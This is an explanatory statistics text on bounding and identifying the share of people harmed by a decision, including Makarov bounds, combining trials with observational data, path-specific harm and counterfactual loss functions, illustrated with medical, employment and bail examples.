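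Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that applying this procedure to every combination of recorded covariates gives the narrowest bounds the data allow. The procedure requires either a randomised trial or unconfoundedness. Covariates raise the lower bound only if the decision helps some groups on average and hurts others. If the new rule had done better in both age groups, the lower bound would have stayed at zero.

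Covariates rarely narrow the range to a single value. Kallus shows that the data identify the harmed share only if, within almost every group whose treatment changes, at least one of the two options gives everyone the same outcome. The under-40s meet this condition, but the older group does not.

The job centre could use the new rule only for people under 40. Compared with the old rule, this would harm nobody and raise the overall success rate to 85%. With less extreme figures, the centre could not be sure that nobody would be harmed. When a policy changes the decision only for groups that do better on average as a result, the lower bound on harm is always zero. The data can therefore never prove that such a policy harms anyone, but they usually cannot rule it out either.

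### Estimating the bounds

With many characteristics, few people share the same combination. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (Deja, 2026) cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no characteristics, five million records from an experiment and another five million from ordinary choices. Only 529 of the 32,768 possible combinations appeared more than 1,300 times in both samples.

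Small groups also produce false signs of harm. Even if a decision affects no one, chance will make some groups look worse off. The lower bound adds up these apparent losses without subtracting the apparent gains, so it rises above zero.

Kallus's estimators reduce this problem by fitting models of the outcomes on one part of the data, applying them to another, and using the recorded outcomes to correct the models' errors. If a model is wrong about which groups lose on average, the estimated range is wider than necessary but still contains the true share of people harmed, apart from sampling error. This holds only if either the model of outcomes or the model of who receives which treatment is correct. In a randomised trial, the experimenters know the treatment probabilities because they set them.

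Kallus applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France that compared standard benefits, counselling from a public provider and counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months (Y = 1 if they did). Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might have approved it, especially if it saved money. Without covariates, the lower bound on the share of people harmed by this change was zero. With covariates, the lower bound was above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, both for this change and for moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Some people must therefore have been worse off under each change.

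The result does not show who those people were. Kallus suggests looking first at the groups with negative average effects, since their average losses produce the lower bound. The covariates in the French data were not very informative, so the bounds tightened only modestly.

Deja instead merges covariate combinations into a few groups, chosen to keep as much information as possible about outcomes. In simulations with 1,500 people, this narrowed the bounds 80% to 85% as much as the full covariates would have. The gain from covariates can be modest in real data. In a breast-cancer study of 192 patients that Deja reviews, the upper bound on the share of patients for whom treatment made the difference fell from 23.7% to 16.8% when patients were divided by covariates, while the lower bound stayed at zero.

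### Outcomes with more than two values

If the job centre measures weekly earnings instead of employment, the new rule harms anyone who earns less under it than under the old rule. Suppose 30% of people earn €300 or less under the new rule and 20% under the old. Then at least 10% of people earn more than €300 under the old rule but not under the new one, so at least 10% are worse off.

A similar comparison gives an upper bound on the share of people harmed. Suppose 55% earn €600 or less under the old rule, and 35% earn less than €600 under the new one. Then at least 20% must earn €600 or less under the old rule and €600 or more under the new one. The new rule harms none of these people, so it harms at most 80% of the population.

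The Makarov bounds, named after the mathematician G. D. Makarov, make both comparisons at every threshold t and keep the most informative:

- **Lower bound:** the largest value of P(Y(1) ≤ t) − P(Y(0) ≤ t).
- **Upper bound:** 1 minus the largest value of P(Y(0) ≤ t) − P(Y(1) < t).

With two outcome values, these bounds reduce to the ones given earlier. Covariates tighten them for the same reason as before. One group may have its largest loss at €300, another at €900, and a third may gain at both. Pooling the groups shrinks or cancels these differences, while averaging the largest gap from each group preserves them.

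Yan and colleagues prove this in *Path-specific harm decomposition*. They also test a simple estimator that inserts estimated distributions directly into the formulas. In one version of their simulation, its intervals contained the true bounds in only 7% of 300 datasets, while intervals from their corrected estimator contained them in every dataset.

Without useful covariates, Makarov bounds can be very wide. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) reanalyses a trial of 500 stroke patients that compared usual care with usual care plus treatment inside the blocked artery. Treated patients did better at every level of the outcome scale. Yet the bounds show only that the treatment harmed between 0% and 62.2% of patients.

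### Assuming how the outcomes pair up

The same stroke analysis narrows the range by assuming positive dependence, which roughly means that patients who would do well without the treatment also tend to do well with it. The largest share of patients the treatment could harm then falls to 48.8%. The assumption seems reasonable for many treatments, but no trial can test it, because it concerns how each patient would do both with and without the treatment, and a trial observes only one of these outcomes.

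Monotonicity is a stronger assumption, and it replaces the range with a single value. If the job centre assumes that the new rule never stops anyone from getting a job, a harmed share of zero follows directly from that assumption. Here the data show that the assumption is false for people aged 40 and over, whose success rate fell.

Chen, Harhay and Li (2026), in *Beyond principal ignorability*, use a scale that runs from monotonicity to the opposite extreme. In the job example, one multiplies the share who find work under both rules by the share who find it under neither, then divides by the product of the harmed and benefiting shares. The larger this odds ratio, the more closely a person's two outcomes resemble each other. With success rates of 60% and 50%, it gives the following harmed shares:

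| Odds ratio | Relation between a person's two outcomes | Harmed share |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Monotonicity | 0% |
| 4 | Fairly similar | 12% |
| 1 | Independent | 20% |
| 0 | As dissimilar as possible | 40% |

The trial cannot determine which row is right, but a table like this shows how much similarity readers must assume to reach a given conclusion.

The harmed share in the row for independence could arise even if the new rule improved everyone's chances. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) considers people whose outcomes are partly a matter of chance, even when everything about them is fixed. Suppose every jobseeker has a 60% chance of finding work under the new rule and a 50% chance under the old, and the two outcomes are independent. The harmed share is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If Wingårdh is right that many people have no definite outcome under the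 decision not made, a harmed share of 20% need not mean that the rule is bad for a fifth of the population.

### Adding data on what people choose

Records of what people do when nobody assigns them a treatment can provide some of the missing information, because their choices, or their doctors' choices, may be related to how the treatment would affect them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the narrowest bounds possible from combining a trial with such records.

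Mueller and Pearl give a striking example in *Personalized Decision Making* (2022). D = 1 means taking a drug and Y = 1 means survival. In the trial, men and women have the same results: 49% survive with the drug and 21% without it. From the trial alone, the drug could harm anywhere from 0 to 21% of either sex. A reply, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), sets out what happens to women who choose for themselves:

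| | Survive | Die |
|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 19% | 51% |
| Avoid the drug | 21% | 9% |

The trial shows that 21% of women would survive without the drug, and 21% of women avoid it and survive, so every woman who would survive without the drug avoids it. The trial also shows that 51% would die with the drug, and 51% take it and die, so every woman who would die with the drug takes it. The drug therefore harms no women, because a woman it harmed would survive without it and die with it, and so would have to both avoid it and take it.

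When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, both among those who take the drug and among those who don't. If all men took it, only 49% would survive. So at least 21% of men avoid the drug and survive, but would die if they took it. The trial shows that the drug would harm at most 21% of men in this way, so the harmed share is exactly 21%.

For other data, let s be the survival rate when people choose for themselves, and let q be the share who either avoid the drug and survive or take it and die. The combined bounds are

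max{0, p₀ − p₁, s − p₁, p₀ − s} ≤ harmed share ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁, q, p₀ + 1 − p₁ − q}.

The harmed share cannot exceed q because anyone whom the drug would harm survives if they avoid it and dies if they take it.

The combination works only if both datasets describe the same population and the drug has the same effect on people who choose it as on those assigned to it. Deja notes that the second condition could fail if, for example, people respond better to a treatment they prefer. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that people outside the trial must receive the treatment they intended to have, and that these relationships must still hold when someone uses the results to make a decision.

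The data can reveal some violations. The share who avoid the drug and survive cannot exceed the trial's survival rate without the drug, and the share who take it and die cannot exceed the trial's death rate with it. The figures for women are exactly at both limits, which makes the answer exact but leaves no room for sampling error. If 22% of women had avoided the drug and survived, instead of 21%, the two datasets would have contradicted each other.

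Tian and Pearl also derived a test of monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms nobody. If it holds, the survival rate under free choice must lie between the rate when nobody takes the drug and the rate when everybody does. Among men, the rate under free choice is 70%, well above the range of 21% to 49%, so monotonicity fails.

More often, the additional data narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. Deja gives the example of a health authority deciding who gets a scarce vaccine first. Trial data show that the vaccine would save between 20% and 57% of older people and between 10% and 55% of younger people. Adding observational data can narrow these ranges to 20% to 40% for older people and 40% to 55% for younger people, which is enough to put younger people first.

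Shahn and Stensrud (2026) show in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* that the harmed share is useful even to someone who does not care about harm as such. An ideal doctor would withhold a treatment from exactly the people it harms, so the harmed share is the most that individual judgement could add to the success rate of treating everyone. They also derive an upper limit on the share of consultations with doctors whose success rate is at least as high as that of treating everyone. Suppose treating everyone raises the success rate by 25 points compared with treating nobody, while usual care raises it by 5. The limit is then 5/25, or 20%. This assumes that no doctor does worse than treating nobody and that doctors' methods are unrelated to the kinds of patient they see.

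### Combining several experiments

*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (Wu and Mao, 2025) shows how to identify the share of people harmed from trials alone. It assumes that, among people with the same outcome under the old option, the success rate under the new option is the same in every trial. At least two trials must differ in the share of people who succeed under the old option.

Suppose a second city tests the job centre's new rule, and the success rate rises from 30% to 48%. Let a be the share of those who would find work under the old rule who would also find it under the new one, and let b be the share of everyone else who would find work under the new rule. The two trials then give two equations:

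- **First city:** 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.60
- **Second city:** 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.48

The solution is a = 90% and b = 30%. Of those who would have found a job under the old rule, 10% would not find one under the new rule. They make up 5% of jobseekers in the first city and 3% in the second. Splitting one trial in two would not help, because both halves would have the same success rates and so give the same equation.

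A third trial makes the assumption testable, because the same a and b must fit all three trials. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, and Wu and Mao warn that the assumption could fail if the trials differ in how closely patients follow the treatment or in what other care they receive.

They applied the method to ten trials of chemotherapy for colon cancer, with 9,102 patients. For survival beyond five years, they estimated that 5.4% of patients who would have survived without chemotherapy would have died with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from below zero to 15.4%, so the data are consistent with no harm. For recurrence within three years, the corresponding estimate was 10.4% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 20.0%). The test did not reject the assumption for either outcome. If the assumption holds, chemotherapy caused a recurrence in some patients, so monotonicity is doubtful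 for that outcome.

### Harm along separate paths

A total can also hide harms that are offset within the same person. Suppose a housing authority offers families vouchers to move to a less poor area, and Y = 1 means good mental health. The offer might affect mental health through an indirect path, by changing how poor the neighbourhood is, or through a direct path, which covers every other way, such as separating people from their friends.

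Yan and colleagues define harm on each path by changing one thing at a time. Direct harm occurs if the offer would make a person worse off with neighbourhood poverty held at the level it would have had without the offer. Indirect harm occurs if, given the offer, the resulting change in neighbourhood poverty makes the person worse off. Their example has two groups of equal size:

| | No offer | Offer, with neighbourhood poverty unchanged | Offer, with its effect on neighbourhood poverty |
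|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Everyone ends up as they would have been without the offer, so the total harmed share is zero. But the direct path harms everyone in group 1 and the indirect path harms everyone in group 2, so each path harms half the population. The harmed shares for the two paths therefore need not add up to the total.

The middle column describes a situation that no trial of the offer can produce for people whose neighbourhood the offer would change. Even estimating the distribution of outcomes in that column requires assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. Randomising the offer does not guarantee this, because families still choose where to live.

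Yan and colleagues applied their bounds to Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment in which housing vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. The outcome was a scale of psychological distress, reversed so that higher values mean less distress.

| Path | Estimated harmed share | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
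| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

They conclude that the offer harmed at least 27% of participants in ways unrelated to neighbourhood poverty. But on a continuous scale, even a tiny decline counts as harm. The lower bound on the total is also surprisingly large. It implies that, among adults with the same recorded characteristics, the offer raised the share at or below some level of mental health by an average of 34 percentage points. A simpler estimator put this bound at 13%, so the result depends heavily on the method. The range for indirect harm, through neighbourhood poverty, is too wide to support any conclusion.

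### Experts who would have been right on their own

Sometimes the decision under study is whether to give an expert an algorithm's advice. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. A doctor might see three possible diagnoses instead of sixteen. The shortlist can help by removing wrong answers, but it causes harm if the expert would have been right without it and is wrong with it.

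To apply the formula of Richens and colleagues, one would start from what experts did with the system and ask how they would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues use what experts did alone to ask how they would have done with the system, so the system can be assessed before anyone deploys it.

If the expert was right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer, the system certainly causes harm, because the expert can no longer choose that answer. The uncertain cases are those in which the right answer is on the shortlist but the other options might lead the expert to a mistake they would not have made alone. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about these cases:

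- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** an expert who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that includes it. Harm then occurs only when the shortlist omits an answer that the expert would have got right, so data on unaided experts identify its rate. Nobody can test this assumption, because it compares two choices by the same expert in the same situation.
- **Interventional monotonicity:** experts are right at least as often, on average, with a shorter list that includes the right answer. An experiment can test this, but it gives only bounds on harm.

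Suppose unaided experts label 77 of 100 images correctly, and the shortlist omits the right answer for 3 of those 77. Of the 23 images they get wrong, the shortlist includes the right answer for 20. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system causes harm in 3 of the 100 decisions. Under interventional monotonicity, experts using the system make at most 20 mistakes on images whose shortlist includes the right answer. In the worst case, they would have got all 20 of those images right alone, so the system causes harm in between 3 and 23 of the 100 decisions. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the lower and upper bounds was often large in their data too.

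The main experiment used 32,431 answers from 145 people who had sorted blurred or distorted photographs into 16 categories without help. The researchers built shortlists of categories with five image classifiers, varied how many categories each list included, and used a statistical model to predict how accurate people would be with them. Another dataset contained 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had actually used such shortlists.

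Every setting that removed any answers caused some harm. This finding does not depend on either monotonicity assumption, because it follows from correct answers being missing from the lists. The method for choosing settings usually kept harm below the chosen limit, but it also rejected some acceptable settings. The settings that made people most accurate exceeded a harm limit of 1% of decisions.

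## Decision rules that count harm more heavily than lost benefit

Knowing exactly what share of people a decision would harm is not enough to determine whether to go ahead with it. In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. A doctor who counts every death equally would give it to all men, because it raises their survival rate by 28 percentage points. If the doctor thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, they might refuse, but they would first have to decide how much worse it is.

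Ben-Michael and colleagues express this judgement by assigning a utility to each of the four medical strata described earlier. D = 1 means the patient is treated, and Y = 1 means the patient survives.

| For this patient, treatment is | Untreated | Treated | Utility gained by treating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Dies | Survives | u_g − c |
| Harmful | Survives | Dies | −u_l − c |
| Harmless | Survives | Survives | −c |
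| Useless | Dies | Dies | −c |

Here u_g is the value of saving a patient, u_l is the loss from causing a death, and c is the cost of the treatment. "Do no harm" means u_l is larger than u_g. If the drug is free (c = 0), giving it to men is worth 0.49u_g − 0.21u_l, which is positive as long as causing a death counts less than 2.33 times as much as preventing one. The drug harms no women, so they should get it whatever the ratio of u_l to u_g.

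An ordinary utility function cannot count harm more heavily than lost benefit, because it gives the same score to every patient who dies after treatment, including those who would have died anyway. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), Koch, Imai and Strzalecki argue that the decision-maker, not the statistician, should choose the utility function.

### Choosing a policy when the strata are unknown

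As before, h is the harmed share, and p₁ and p₀ are now a group's survival rates with and without treatment. Treatment saves a share p₁ − p₀ + h, so the expected gain from treating the group is

u_g(p₁ − p₀) − (u_l − u_g)h − c.

If u_g = 1, this is the harm-averse objective of Richens and colleagues, with no treatment as the default action and λ = u_l − 1. A trial identifies everything in the objective except h. When u_l = u_g, the term containing h disappears, and the rule is to treat if the average benefit exceeds the cost.

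Suppose 50% of a group survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, so that h lies between 0 and 20%. With u_g = 1, u_l = 3 and c = 0, treating gains 0.3 per patient if it harms nobody and loses 0.1 if it harms 20%, so the data do not show whether treating is better than withholding treatment.

Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by picking a comparison policy and then choosing whichever decision has the smallest possible loss relative to it in the worst case. They consider three comparisons, which give these results for the group:

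| Comparison policy | Most that treating could lose | Most that withholding could lose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.1 | 0 | Withhold |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 0.3 | Treat |
| The best policy for someone who knew h | 0.1 | 0.3 | Treat |

The rules are simple when treatment is free and u_l is r times u_g, with r above 1. Compared with treating nobody, a group should get the treatment only if it multiplies the survival rate by at least r when p₁ + p₀ is less than 100%, or divides the death rate by at least r otherwise. In the example, the death rate falls from 50% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, which is not enough when r is 3. Compared with the best policy for someone who knew h, the required factor is only (1 + r)/2, which is 2 when r is 3. Compared with treating everybody, any average benefit is enough.

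Two doctors with the same data and the same view of how bad it is to cause a death can reach opposite decisions if they compare treatment with different policies. Treating nobody is a natural comparison for a new drug, but less so for a treatment that most hospitals already use.

### An application to intensive care

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied these rules to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors insert a catheter into the pulmonary artery. The procedure can lead to life-saving treatment, but a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues found that it raised mortality on average. The data cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. Y = 1 means the patient survived for thirty days. Doctors chose which patients to catheterise, so the analysis assumes unconfoundedness given the recorded health and social characteristics.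 On that assumption, the procedure raised thirty-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

The researchers set u_g at 1 and varied u_l from 0.5 to 2. One set of rules used only a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights, the rule was to catheterise only patients who had no such order and whose estimated chance of survival was below 50%. When the comparison was treating nobody, raising u_l lowered the cut-off until no patient would have the procedure. When the comparison was treating everybody, lowering u_l below 1 extended the rule to nearly all patients without an order and most of those with one, even though the average effect on many of them was harmful.

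A second set of rules used small decision trees built from ten clinical measurements. For these, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the largest share of patients that each policy could harm and the largest share that it could fail to save:

| Policy | Could harm up to | Could fail to save up to |
|---|---|---|
| Catheterise almost nobody | Almost 0% | 25% |
| Equal weights | 6% | Just over 18% |
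| Catheterise almost everybody | 30% | Almost 0% |

These are upper bounds, and the true shares could be much smaller. Estimated mortality was lowest with equal weights, as expected of a rule designed to maximise survival. With a high u_l, the rule catheterised almost nobody, which reduced the possible harm from 6% to nearly nothing, but more patients would die overall.

### Limiting harm instead of weighting it

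Few hospitals could say whether causing a death is 1.5 or 2 times as bad as failing to prevent one. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a policymaker can instead limit the share of patients harmed and then minimise the share who miss a useful treatment. When the comparison is with treating nobody or treating everybody, each limit corresponds to some ratio of u_l to u_g. In *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) develop methods for keeping the harm rate below a set limit when the data give only bounds on it, and apply them to the same catheterisation data.

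*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) shows which groups should change treatment first under such a limit. Each group's score is the average gain from its best treatment divided by the largest share of its members that the change could harm. Groups with the highest scores switch first, until the possible harm reaches the limit.

The paper's illustration includes two equally large groups. The best treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in the first group and from 55% to 95% in the second. The first group gains more on average (50 points against 40), but the treatment could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with 5% of the second group. Dividing the average gain by the maximum share harmed gives scores of 3.3 and 8. If the limit on possible harm is 2.5% of the whole population, treating all of the second group reaches that limit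 and raises the overall success rate by 20 points. Under the same limit, only a third of the first group could be treated instead, which would raise the overall rate by about 8 points.

The ranking depends on possible harm, which may differ greatly from actual harm. If the treatment harms nobody in the first group, the limit needlessly denies its members a large benefit. Assuming positive dependence between the outcomes can change the ranking. Scauda and colleagues reanalysed I-SPY2, a breast-cancer trial with data on 987 patients, and found that accounting for harm could change which combinations of treatment and patient subgroup deserved lower priority for further testing.

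### Which losses the data can identify

All these methods work around not knowing the share of people harmed. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) establishes exactly when a decision-maker does not need to know it. The paper uses losses instead of utilities, so lower numbers are better. An ordinary loss depends on the decision and its outcome, while a counterfactual loss may depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. The risk of a policy is its expected loss.

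Suppose there are K possible decisions, and let y stand for the full list of a person's potential outcomes, with yₖ the outcome under decision k. A loss is additive if one can write it as

ℓ(d, y, x) = a(y, x) + Σₖ wₖ(d, yₖ, x).

Each weight wₖ scores the outcome that decision k would produce, given the actual decision d and the person's covariates x, so it can depend on only one potential outcome. The term a can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it cannot depend on the decision.

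The theorem requires unconfoundedness and overlap, which means that at every combination of recorded covariates, each decision has some chance of being made. Under these assumptions, the data identify the difference in risk between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. The risk of a policy π is then

R(π) = Σ_d Σₖ Σ_v E[wₖ(d, v, X) × π(d | X) × P(Y = v | D = k, X)] + C,

where v runs over the possible outcomes. The factor π(d | X) is the probability that the policy chooses d for someone with covariates X, and P(Y = v | D = k, X) is the rate of outcome v among similar people who received decision k. C is the average of a. Nobody can calculate C from the data in general, but it is the same for every policy and cancels when one policy is compared with another. If a is zero, the data identify each policy's risk as well as the differences.

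The formula proves half of the theorem, because it uses only one potential outcome at a time, and unconfoundedness makes the distribution of each one available from the records. East County and West County illustrate the other half. Replacing one dangerous and one safe arrestee in East County with one preventable and one backlash arrestee produces West County, and the two counties have the same data. Let Δ be the loss from detaining someone minus the loss from releasing them. The data can identify the average of Δ only if the replacement leaves it unchanged, which requires

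Δ(dangerous) + Δ(safe) = Δ(preventable) + Δ(backlash).

Any Δ that meets this condition is the sum of one term that depends on Y(0) and another that depends on Y(1). With more decisions or outcomes, there are more replacements of this kind, and Koch and Imai use linear algebra to show that a loss difference that none of them changes must be a sum of terms that each depend on only one potential outcome. Setting a equal to the loss under some reference decision then gives the additive form.

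### Why "do no harm" fails the test

In the medical example, the same condition applies to the last column of the first table. The entries for harmless and useless treatment add up to −2c, and those for useful and harmful treatment add up to u_g − u_l − 2c. The sums are equal, and the loss is therefore additive, only if u_g = u_l. This means that saving a responder, a patient who would survive only with treatment, is worth as much as sparing a patient whom treatment would kill. Under "do no harm" the two are not worth the same, and the data cannot identify how much this difference contributes to the expected loss.

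With two decisions and two outcomes, a counterfactual loss has eight values, one for each decision in each of the four strata. Additivity imposes a single restriction on these values, and a doctor who follows "do no harm" must violate it.

The theorem concerns what the data can identify in every possible population, so the data from one population may still settle a particular choice. In the group whose survival rises from 50% to 80%, a doctor with u_l = 2 can be sure that treating is better than withholding, because treatment harms at most 20% of patients and so gains at least 0.1 per patient.

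### Two options and three

With two options, an additive counterfactual loss always ranks policies in the same order as some ordinary loss that depends only on the decision and the actual outcome. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a death and 0.1 to the cost of treatment. The doctor also assigns a regret loss of 0.5 if the patient would have survived under the other decision and 0.25 if the patient would have died under it. The doctor would make the same choices with no regret and a loss of 1.25 for a death. Either way, treatment is worthwhile if it raises survival by more than 8 percentage points. With no regret and the original loss of 1 for a death, the threshold would be 10 points.

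A comparison of two options involves only two potential outcomes, one for each option, so an ordinary loss can attach each outcome's score to the option that produces it. With three options, the difference in loss between two of them may also depend on what would have happened under the third, which an ordinary loss cannot represent.

Koch and Imai describe the additional information as the difficulty of a decision. An ordinary loss measures accuracy, meaning whether the chosen option turned out well. With three or more options, an additive loss can also depend on how many of the other options would have turned out well, so that a good result counts for more when few of them would have. This changes the ranking of policies only if the penalty for overlooking a successful alternative depends on which option was chosen instead.

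### Release, supervise or detain

Koch and Imai illustrate this with a judge who can release an arrestee on a promise to return, release them under supervision such as electronic monitoring, or detain them. They set Y = 1 if the arrestee commits no new crime, which is the good outcome for the public. The earlier bail tables use the opposite coding. Koch and Imai also assume that detention prevents all new crime.

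The judge's loss has four parts:

- A new crime costs 1.
- Release costs nothing, supervision costs 0.03 and detention costs 0.3.
- Needless severity costs r for each milder option under which a detained arrestee would have committed no crime, and r/10 if the judge supervises someone who would have committed no crime if simply released.
- Harm to the public costs an extra v if the judge releases someone whom supervision would have kept from crime, or supervises someone who commits a crime only because of the supervision.

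In their invented population, 20% of arrestees would commit no crime under any decision, 25% would commit one only if released without supervision, 20% only if supervised, and 35% unless detained. The crime rate is therefore 60% under release and 55% under supervision. With r = 0.8 and v = 1.5, the expected losses are:

| Decision | Crime and cost of the decision | Adding needless severity | Adding harm to the public |
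|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.975 |
| Supervise | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.912 |
| Detain | 0.300 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Best decision | Detain | Release | Supervise |

The penalty for needless severity is additive, so to calculate it the judge needs to know that 40% of arrestees would commit no crime if released and 45% would commit none if supervised, but not how much these two groups overlap. Without the penalty for harm to the public, detention is best if r is below about 0.35, supervision is best if r is between about 0.35 and 0.5, and release is best if r is above 0.5.

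No ordinary loss can reproduce this penalty. At r = 0.4, supervision is better than detention in the population above. If only 20% of arrestees, instead of 40%, would stay out of trouble when released without supervision, detention becomes better because fewer detentions are needless. But the crime rates under supervision and detention have not changed, and an ordinary loss would compare the two options using only those rates.

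Oddly, the penalty is 2r for a detained arrestee who would have committed no crime under either milder option, and r for someone who would have committed none under only one of those options. A judge might prefer the same penalty whenever at least one milder option would have worked, but that penalty would depend jointly on the outcomes under both options, and the data would not identify it.

The penalty for harm to the public has this problem too, because it depends on what the same person would do under release and under supervision. A second court could have identical records but a different best decision:

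| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| No crime under any decision | 20% | 10% |
| Crime only if released without supervision | 25% | 35% |
| Crime only if supervised | 20% | 30% |
| Crime unless detained | 35% | 25% |
| Crime rate under release | 60% | 60% |
| Crime rate under supervision | 55% | 55% |
| Expected loss from release | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| Expected loss from supervision | 0.912 | 1.062 |
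| Expected loss from detention | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Monotonicity, the assumption that a stricter decision is at least as good at preventing crime for every arrestee, would remove the ambiguity. Koch and Imai prove that, under this assumption, every counterfactual loss is additive when outcomes have two values. With K decisions, only K + 1 patterns of potential outcomes remain, and the crime rates under the K decisions determine how common each pattern is. The replacements that changed the average loss without changing the data are no longer possible, because they require arrestees who would commit a crime under a stricter decision but not under a more lenient one.

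In the medical example, this assumption also removes the reason for an asymmetric loss, because u_l applies to nobody if treatment never kills anyone. In the bail example, part of the penalty for harm to the public remains. Monotonicity implies that 5% of arrestees would commit a crime only if released without supervision, and that none would do so only if supervised. The expected losses are then 0.675 for release, 0.612 for supervision and 0.980 for detention, so a judge who relied on the assumption would choose supervision in both courts. This would be the wrong choice in the second court, where detention is better. The assumption also led to the wrong choice in West County.

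## Whether it is coherent to weigh outcomes that never happened

A doctor who follows "do no harm" counts a death more heavily if the patient would have lived without treatment. Some statisticians think this is a mistake. They think the doctor should consider only how likely similar patients are to survive with and without the treatment, not what would have happened to this patient under the other choice.

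### Deciding by averages alone

Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn argue for this view in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. For each patient, the doctor looks up the recovery rates with treatment (p₁) and without it (p₀) among people with the same recorded characteristics, and treats if p₁ is higher. If doses are scarce, the doctor treats patients with the largest p₁ − p₀ first. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries, and a trial identifies both rates.

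Sarvet and Stensrud define harm to match this approach in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. A treatment causes interventionist harm if

E[U(Y(1)) | L = l] < E[U(Y(0)) | L = l],

where U is utility and L stands for the recorded characteristics for which the doctor knows whether treatment helps or hurts on average. An experiment can measure each side of the inequality.

When two treatments have the same death rate, choosing one over the other can cause counterfactual harm without interventionist harm. If some patients would survive only on the first and others only on the second, giving everyone the same treatment counterfactually harms somebody, whichever treatment is chosen. Yet a doctor who prescribes either one meets the ordinary standard of care. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that "do no harm", as medicine applies it, cannot simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm.

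Dawid and Senn also argue that thinking about potential outcomes cannot improve a decision. A patient's pair of potential outcomes is like a test result that the doctor never sees. Suppose a blood test would show whether a treatment suits a patient, but the laboratory has lost the result. The doctor could work out the recovery rate for each possible result and average these rates, weighted by how common each result is. That average is just the recovery rate for all patients, so the calculation doesn't help the doctor decide.

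This argument works if only recovery matters, but that assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether a doctor is wrong to think a death caused by treatment is worse than other deaths.

A more direct objection is that weighing outcomes that never happened can lead to more deaths. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. If a doctor requires the benefit to be at least three times the harm, no man gets the drug, because 49% is less than 3 × 21%. Only 21% of men then survive, compared with 49% if all of them took it. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

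### What equal averages can hide

Mueller and Pearl defend the counterfactual approach with the example of a drug that relieves pain for a while. In a trial, 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. Mueller and Pearl say that everyone would want it in the first case, but that in the second it would scare away people who do not urgently need the relief.

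But a patient who cannot tell whether the drug would save or kill them has a 10% chance of dying whether or not they take it. If they refuse the drug, they give up the pain relief without becoming any safer. Refusing makes sense only if dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

Mueller and Pearl's second reason is more practical. Both sexes gain equally from the drug on average, but researchers who learn that it harms some men and no women have grounds to look for a marker that identifies the men it would kill. If they found one and doctors withheld the drug from those men, 70% of men would survive instead of 49%.

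Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the data already contain such a marker, namely what each person would choose. In the survey, 70% of each sex took the drug and 30% avoided it. Combining the survey with the trial gives average survival rates for each group:

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would take it | 70% | 0% |
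| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would take it | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 100% | 70% |

For example, 49% of men given the drug in the trial survive, and in the survey 49% of all men choose to take it and survive. Men who would avoid the drug must therefore all die if they are made to take it. The drug harms these men in the interventionist sense, and the doctor can identify them by asking what they want. Letting men choose gives the 70% survival rate that Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach with a marker.

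Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two approaches always agree on whether such data show any harm. This follows from the combined lower bound on the harmed share, which is the largest of 0, p₀ − p₁, s − p₁ and p₀ − s, where s is the survival rate when people choose for themselves. The difference s − p₁ is the survival lost if everyone who would avoid the drug has to take it, and p₀ − s is the survival gained if everyone who would take the drug goes without. These two differences add up to p₀ − p₁, so the bound is above zero only if the drug lowers average survival in at least one of the two groups.

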